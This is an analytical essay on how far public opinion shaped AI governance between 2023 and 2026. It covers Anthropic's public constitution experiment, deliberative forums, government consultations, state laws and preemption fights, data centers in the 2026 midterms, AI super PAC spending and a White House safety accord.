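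To decide which statements to keep, the team needed a rule that wouldn't simply favor the majority. Software sorted participants into two groups with similar voting patterns. For each statement, the team estimated the share of each group that would agree, and multiplied the two shares:

score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

Suppose 70% of participants are in group A and 30% in group B. A statement supported by 98% of A and 60% of B has 87% support overall but scores only 0.59. One supported by 85% of A and 86% of B has slightly less support overall (85%) but scores 0.73. Only the second would make the list, because the team set the cutoff at 0.723 to get 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. Researchers then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions to the model.

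*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this is still a kind of majority rule. The objection is partly right. The formula gives each of the two voting groups something close to a veto, but it doesn't protect a minority spread across both. If 5% of each group rejected a statement because it would harm them, and everyone else accepted it, the score would still be 0.90.

### How the public's model differed

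The team trained two models that were identical except for their constitutions. The two constitutions shared about half of their concepts. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid.

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
| --- | --- | --- |
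| General knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, as rated by people (Elo points) | 6 | 8 |
| Social bias (BBQ) | Lower in all nine categories | Higher in all nine categories |

The models' harmlessness ratings differed by 22 Elo points, a barely significant gap that means raters would prefer one model to the other about 53% of the time. So public input didn't make the model noticeably worse at anything, and may have made it fairer. Bias fell most for disability, which fits the public's emphasis on accessibility.

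The models also responded differently to controversial questions. When someone asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model trained on the public's principles explained the evidence that it was real, and the other model declined to answer. But the public's model more often declined to answer questions about political opinions. As a result, its answers matched Americans' opinions slightly less well, by two to three points across the political spectrum. This makes sense if people want a chatbot to be impartial rather than to agree with them.

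The experiment didn't measure whether the model obeyed each principle, as *C3AI* (2025) also points out. Participants also didn't say what should happen when two principles conflict. Huang and colleagues left that to the model and acknowledge that such trade-offs need much more human input. Setting priorities among AI risks consists almost entirely of trade-offs, so the method would need a big addition before anyone could use it to set them.

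### OpenAI's grants and later exercises

In 2023 OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 each for outside experiments in collecting democratic input on how AI systems should behave. In August 2025 it published the results of its own exercise, in which about 1,000 people from around the world ranked possible answers from its models. The company compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Where the two differed, OpenAI decided which changes to accept and revised some passages.

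Stanford's lab later ran a joint forum on AI agents for several companies, including Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal, with 503 participants from the United States and India. A joint forum makes it harder for one company to tailor the questions to its own product. But all of these companies want to sell or use agents, so they have little reason to ask whether people want agents.

### What participants were allowed to decide

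The exercises all promised the public a voice, but they differed in what the public was consulted on and in who could overrule it.

| Subject | Exercises | Who had the final say |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A model's manners | Collective Constitutional AI, OpenAI's survey, Meta's forums | The company |
| A policy | The Belgian, Irish and Swiss panels, Snohomish County | Ministers, legislators or county officials |
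| The direction of research | The People's Panel, as adviser to one research project | The researchers |

The last row is nearly empty. After the summit, members of the People's Panel advised Public Voices in AI, a British research project. According to the project's *How to build the AI-enabled society*, they guided its work on a web comic about AI and commented on guidance for researchers and developers. The members did have influence, but the project was small and already favored participation. None of the exercises had participants decide how to divide money between preventing extinction, fraud and unemployment, the question on which experts and the public are said to disagree.

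Questions about how a model should behave can still involve serious risks, such as whether a chatbot should refuse dangerous requests or pretend to be someone's partner. But these questions come after a company has decided whether to build the model, how powerful to make it and when to release it.

### Whether participation is a cover

Critics suspect that organizers want the public's endorsement more than its advice. Mona Sloane and colleagues warned in 2020 of "participation-washing", and *Power to the People?*, by Abeba Birhane and colleagues, raised a related concern about company exercises. Petit and Oleart call the Belgian panel "citizenwashing", meaning that officials used citizens to build support for policies that technology companies had already influenced.

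Petit and Oleart's best evidence is that the EU's institutions had agreed on the AI Act on December 9, 2023, eleven weeks before the panel first met. The organizers asked for broad "visions" rather than recommendations, partly because they feared that specific advice on a fast-moving technology would soon be out of date. As a result, the panel produced little that anyone could adopt or reject. Petit and Oleart conclude that the organizers never designed the output to serve a concrete policy objective.

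The claim that the panel's conclusions matched the interests of big technology companies is less convincing. The citizens wrote that a few companies, such as OpenAI, held too much power and that such monopolies could endanger democracy. They also suggested taxing robots to pay for training.

Organizers reply that some input is better than none, particularly as companies grow more powerful. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* argues that people affected by a program have a right to comment on it and to understand the reasons for it, and that democratic input is essential for holding AI companies accountable. The principle is sound, but a company is accountable only if somebody can make it answer. Meta's own account, *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (Broxmeyer, 2024), presents the published results as useful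 to companies, researchers and governments, but a company that offers its findings in this way remains free to ignore them.

Judging these exercises by whether their results were used is fairer than judging them by motive, and on that measure the company exercises did better than their critics might expect. In 2024, Anthropic took a principle on respect for disability rights from the public's constitution and added it to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. OpenAI changed its Model Spec. Both changes can be traced to the exercises, though they were small and required little from the companies. At the end of the Belgian panel, a foreign ministry official promised to pass its work on to politicians. Public Voices in AI criticises the British government for leaving the country's experts on public involvement, and the groups they work with, out of its AI Opportunities Action Plan.

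The charge that these exercises serve as cover is strongest where the main decision came before the exercise, as in Belgium. It is weakest where the organizers said in advance what the public's answers would change, as in Anthropic's experiment, though Anthropic could make that promise because so little was at stake. Austin (2026) argues in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that a handful of executives and officials still make the most important decisions about AI in private, despite the companies' stated commitment to democratic governance.

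### Proposals for national and global assemblies

Several groups want to give citizens a role in those larger decisions. In June 2026 an Irish parliamentary committee recommended a national citizens' assembly on AI, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Ireland has already held citizens' assemblies on abortion and gender equality. A report described in the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* called for a permanent assembly, which would at least avoid the long wait for a new panel each time the technology changes.

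Others think AI needs a global assembly. According to the Living Library's summary, a 2024 report by Connected by Data describes five possible designs, including a citizens' review of AI summits and an independent global body. In September 2026, the Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign for citizen deliberation in international AI governance, was still designing its community assemblies.

In the most ambitious plan, *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) proposes a citizens' assembly to decide how fast the most advanced AI should develop. The assembly would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI companies and national governments. Citizens would decide a question that Belgium's organizers excluded, and no company or ministry could choose the experts.

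However, an independent assembly's decisions would be harder to enforce. Snohomish County's residents advised officials who ran the services in question and could act on what they heard. If a global assembly answered to no government, no government would be obliged to carry out its decisions, and a company that disliked its verdict could keep training its models. Landemore's assembly would be much harder to use as cover than the Belgian panel was, but it would need at least one powerful state to promise in advance to enforce the result.

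## Consultations, elections and laws: whether public priorities reach decisions

A citizens' assembly on AI would need a government to enforce its decisions. Governments already hear from the public by inviting comments on their plans and holding elections. Between 2023 and 2026, people used both to express their views on AI, and elections had far more effect than comments, though mostly on data centers.

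### Consultations in three countries

Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, compared how Australia, Colombia and the United States invited comments on AI. They picked countries that had published the comments, so their sample probably leans towards more open governments.

| | Australia | Colombia | United States |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subject | Safe and responsible AI | A roadmap for ethical AI | AI models that anyone can download |
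| Open for comment | June 1 to August 4, 2023 | January 29 to February 6, 2024 | February 20 to March 27, 2024 |
| Written comments | 510 | 73 | 326 |
| Share from individuals | 36% | 1% | 74% |
| Official answer | Interim response after five months | Final roadmap after six days | Report after four months |

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) publicized its consultation mainly through speeches in Washington and a notice in the government's official journal. It asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most people answered only a few. Colombia's science ministry released its draft two days before its consultation opened but didn't attach it to the invitation, and one respondent had trouble finding it.

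Australia made the most effort, with roundtables and an online town hall that drew 345 people. During the consultation, an official inquiry reported on Robodebt, an automated scheme that had unlawfully demanded money from welfare recipients. That scandal may have made more people want to comment.

It is hard to tell how many commenters were ordinary citizens. Colombia's form sorted people by sector, with 58% in academia, so the 1% probably understates how many spoke only for themselves. A third of the American individuals were anonymous, and Aaronson and Moreno think most respondents there were insiders with a stake in the subject.

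Aaronson and Moreno also criticize all three governments for hearing from less than 1% of their people. Who commented matters more than how many did, since even thousands of volunteers may not represent a country, as the open meetings on GM crops showed. A consultation is better at collecting arguments and experiences than at measuring what most people want, but to collect them it has to reach people who know about different harms.

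### What officials did with the comments

Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments was truly responsive. Colombia's ministry told them that its staff had carefully analyzed the comments and included relevant ones in the final roadmap. But the final version kept the draft's structure and content, and the ministry didn't mark any changes.

On March 21, six days before the comment period ended, the head of the US NTIA said his agency had "listened to concerns". In July, the agency's report advised against restricting downloadable models for the time being, which many of the anonymous commenters had strongly favored. The comments may have influenced the report, or the agency may have reached the same view without them. The report didn't show how the comments had affected it, so there is no evidence that the agency acted on them.

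The verdict seems too harsh on Australia. Its government published what it had heard and matched concerns to planned measures, including a temporary group of experts to help design safeguards. Some submissions had asked for specialized oversight, so in this case public comment gave experts a larger role. However, the group's work ended in September 2024. In December 2025 a new national AI plan dropped the mandatory safeguards the government had been considering, so the comments influenced the proposal but did not change the law.

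Most people don't seem to expect governments to follow the views they express in consultations. Aaronson and Moreno cite a survey of wealthy democracies in which an average of 32% thought their government would be likely to adopt such views.

### Comments on America's AI Action Plan

In February 2025, the Trump administration asked for ideas for a national AI plan and received more than 10,000 comments, about 30 times as many as the NTIA had received. The plan's stated goals were to strengthen America's position in AI and to keep burdensome rules from slowing private companies, so anyone who wanted more rules had to argue against the plan's purpose.

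The best-known submissions conflicted on copyright. OpenAI asked for relief from state AI laws and for the freedom to train models on copyrighted material. More than 400 actors, directors, musicians and others in entertainment asked the government not to weaken copyright.

The plan, which appeared in July, mainly aimed to speed up private innovation, build infrastructure and extend American leadership, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*. It didn't mention copyright, so neither OpenAI nor the artists got what they wanted on that issue. OpenAI got part of what it wanted on state laws, because the plan encouraged federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding money. The plan also included worker retraining and research on interpreting and controlling AI systems, which are closer to the concerns of the public and of safety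 researchers.

A few prominent submissions can't represent 10,000 comments, and the plan's match with industry's requests doesn't prove that industry's comments influenced it. President Trump had already made American dominance in AI his goal in an executive order that January. The plan's emphasis does differ from the public's in the AP-NORC poll of September 2026, in which far more people gave high ratings to human control and protecting workers than to promoting innovation or competing with China. But the poll came 14 months after the plan, so it can only show a mismatch with later opinion.

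### State laws and the attempts to override them

American states have done more than Congress to regulate AI. In late 2025, California and New York enacted laws that make the largest developers publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents. These laws mainly address dangers that safety researchers emphasize. California also regulated companion chatbots in October 2025, after reports of suicides among teenage users. That law is closer to the fears people volunteered to Pew about AI's effect on human relationships.

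Federal politicians have tried several times to override such laws. Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year freeze on state AI regulation, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told his advisers to draft a national framework that would replace many of those laws. The entry *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, listed the framework as proposed but not enacted as of July 2026. Another executive order in June 2026 aimed to promote innovation, reduce regulation and protect computer systems from attack, according to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026).

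Most Americans wanted caution, and public worry probably made the 99–1 vote easier, but organized groups with specific complaints gave senators a reason to act. Senators were hearing from governors and state attorneys general of both parties, who were defending their own powers. Marsha Blackburn, the Republican who led the move to strip out the freeze, was particularly concerned about children and performers.

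### Data centers on the ballot

AI became a major issue in the November 2026 elections largely because of data centers. Chow (2026) argues in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centers helped Democrats win control of Congress. PBS News (2026) reports in *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* that Democrats who ended long Republican control of the governorships in Texas, Ohio and Georgia had campaigned against data centers.

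The clearest results came from direct votes. *The GOP Wasn't the Only Midterms Loser* (Arria, 2026) reported that voters approved 40 of the 41 ballot measures meant to rein in data centers. This is strong evidence that public priorities reached decisions, because the vote itself was the decision, but it covers only the places that held such a vote.

Data centers were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most important one, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about 4 in 10 voters named the economy as the top issue facing the country and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy, which leaves roughly 3 in 10 for all other issues, including immigration, health care and AI.

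Some claims about AI's part in the result are weak. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) scored members of Congress on AI policy and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost their seats were "AI boosters". But Newsweek didn't compare them with the Republicans who won. If 85% of Republicans in close races were boosters, we would expect about 13 of the 15 losers to be boosters even if nobody had voted on AI. The president's party also usually loses seats in midterm elections.

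Voters who opposed data centers weren't necessarily thinking about the risks of AI. Larry Huynh, a Democratic consultant, told Newsweek that the election was about "costs and corruption", and that people saw builders getting tax breaks while their own electric bills went up. Some voters may have wanted to slow AI down because they feared for their jobs or for humanity, but the election results don't show how many did.

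Data centers were the AI issue that moved votes, although they topped neither the polls nor the experts' lists. In Annenberg's summer survey, more people expected AI to harm privacy, children's safety and jobs than expected it to harm the environment. Data centers had practical advantages as a political issue because residents could see them, they seemed to affect household bills, and local officials could refuse them permission.

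### Money from two sides of the AI industry

AI companies and their investors also tried to influence the midterms through super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. They spent $79 million on races for 68 seats in Congress, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Most of it came from two networks:

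- Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national set of rules that overrides state laws. Its biggest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.
- Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. The company required that its own donations, which went to an associated non-profit, not pay for election campaigns, according to Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*.

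Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's law on advanced AI, who ran in a Democratic congressional primary in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost despite Public First's larger spending, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

Both networks then became more cautious. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Leading the Future's largest expenditure on such a race was $4.8 million in support of Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, who called her "Data Center Darline", won.

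Most of the Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races lost, including those backed by the network that wants stricter rules. This suggests that party mattered more than which side of the AI debate paid for the advertising, so the losses don't show that voters punished candidates for taking AI money.

White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, reported that the side backed by cryptocurrency and AI money had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to be called. This figure needs care because about $170 million of the $250 million came from the cryptocurrency industry (White, 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*).

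The two AI networks disagreed over how strictly to regulate AI developers, so their contest was largely an argument within the industry. Neither focused on job losses or privacy. By Newsweek's count, groups on the Democratic side spent about $140 million on advertising against data centers, more than both networks spent together.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary promises about AI safety. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page text that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing" and refers vaguely to future laws. President Trump called the accord "morally binding".

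In December, the companies agreed on dates, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The table shows each commitment next to the closest expert warning and public demand.

| Commitment | Deadline | Closest expert warning | Closest public demand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Form an internal safety team | December 31, 2026 | Agents may act against instructions | Keep AI under human control |
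| Hire an external auditor | December 31, 2026 | Companies need outside evaluators | Make companies meet independent standards |
| Announce a roadmap for technical controls | December 31, 2026 | Nobody has solved alignment and monitoring | Keep AI under human control |
| Put minimum internal standards in place | January 31, 2027 | Companies need shared standards | Make companies meet independent standards |
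| Aim to hold a review by an independent board committee | January 31, 2027 | Companies need outside checks | Hold distrusted leaders to account |

The accord only partly covers the demands that experts and the public share. Its standards are internal, while most Americans in the Quinnipiac poll wanted independent ones. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The accord does not limit the pace of AI development, although most Americans thought AI was advancing too fast and employees of leading AI companies had asked for help to make a slowdown possible. It also omits jobs and privacy, which mattered a lot to the public and much less to the best-known safety advocates. When Trump announced the accord, he also backed more data centers, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*. Five weeks later, voters rejected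 data centers in ballot measures.

Who took part helps to explain this. TechSpot names Musk, Brockman, Dario Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google and Jensen Huang among the executives who met Trump. According to *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026), Zuckerberg had started thinking about the pact only the week before, at a state dinner. That left no time for a public consultation. The December meeting was between the companies and a government task force under the director of national intelligence, so unions, consumer groups and local residents had no obvious way to take part.

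Experts' warnings clearly affected the subject of the accord, which followed a summer of safety failures and appeals from inside the companies. But Zuckerberg and Huang, who had opposed a slowdown, could sign it without giving up anything important. Amodei, who had called for a slower pace, also signed but called it only "a start". Public opinion had at most a general influence. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Zuckerberg stressed the need to build public confidence in the technology. That approach treats the public as people to reassure and leaves the choice of priorities to the companies.

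The promises could still become harder to ignore, because a lawmaker who wants to question a company about safety now has a list of them, with dates, to ask about. The law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) predicted more oversight from Congress after the midterms. It advised companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check them against what they tell regulators and state attorneys general.

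### Why a shared concern can have little effect

A politician needs to know how many people hold an opinion and how many would change their vote because of it. Suppose 70,000 of a district's 100,000 voters favor an AI safety law and 30,000 oppose it. If 1% of the supporters and 5% of the opponents would change their vote over the law, a member of Congress who backs it gains 700 votes and loses 1,500. If the issue were more salient to supporters, so that 3% of them would change their vote, the member would gain 2,100 votes and come out ahead, even though the law would be no more popular.

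Voters also need candidates who differ on the issues they care about. On Newsweek's scale from 1 (AI skeptic) to 5 (AI booster), Republicans in Congress averaged 3.64 on data centers and Democrats 1.97, but the parties were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security. Someone angry about a data center therefore had a reason to switch parties, while someone who wanted more protection for workers from AI had little reason to. Even so, CBS News found that most Republican voters opposed having a data center in their area and still voted mainly for Republicans. Ballot measures avoid this problem by letting people vote on one issue without abandoning their party.

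Organized interests matter most when few voters are paying attention. A company can send lobbyists to every meeting on a bill, while millions of mildly worried people have no one there. The midterms show that money is much less reliable once voters have noticed an issue, but losing elections doesn't end an industry's access to government. During the same campaign, six companies got a pact from the White House that they could accept.

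Page and Shapiro (1983), in *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy*, examined 357 shifts in American public opinion between 1935 and 1979. Policy moved in the same direction as opinion in 43% of cases, in the opposite direction in 22%, and not at all in 33%. The two moved together more often when the shift in opinion was large and lasting and the issue was salient. Opinion and policy can both respond to the same events, so these figures don't prove that the public caused the changes.

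Gilens and Page (2014) were more pessimistic in *Testing Theories of American Politics*. Across 1,779 proposed policy changes, they found that the views of average citizens had almost no independent effect once they accounted for wealthy people and interest groups. Critics replied that middle-income and wealthy Americans agreed on about 90% of those proposals, and that middle-income Americans got their way almost half the time on the rest. The AI accord raises the same difficulty. Experts, some executives and the public all wanted outside checks, so nobody can tell from the result whose wishes influenced it.

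Opinion on AI has fit fairly well with the pattern that Page and Shapiro describe. The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI was the same in 2026 as in 2023, and Congress passed no broad AI law in that time. Opposition to local data centers rose sharply over a few months in 2026, and voters and candidates acted on it that autumn.
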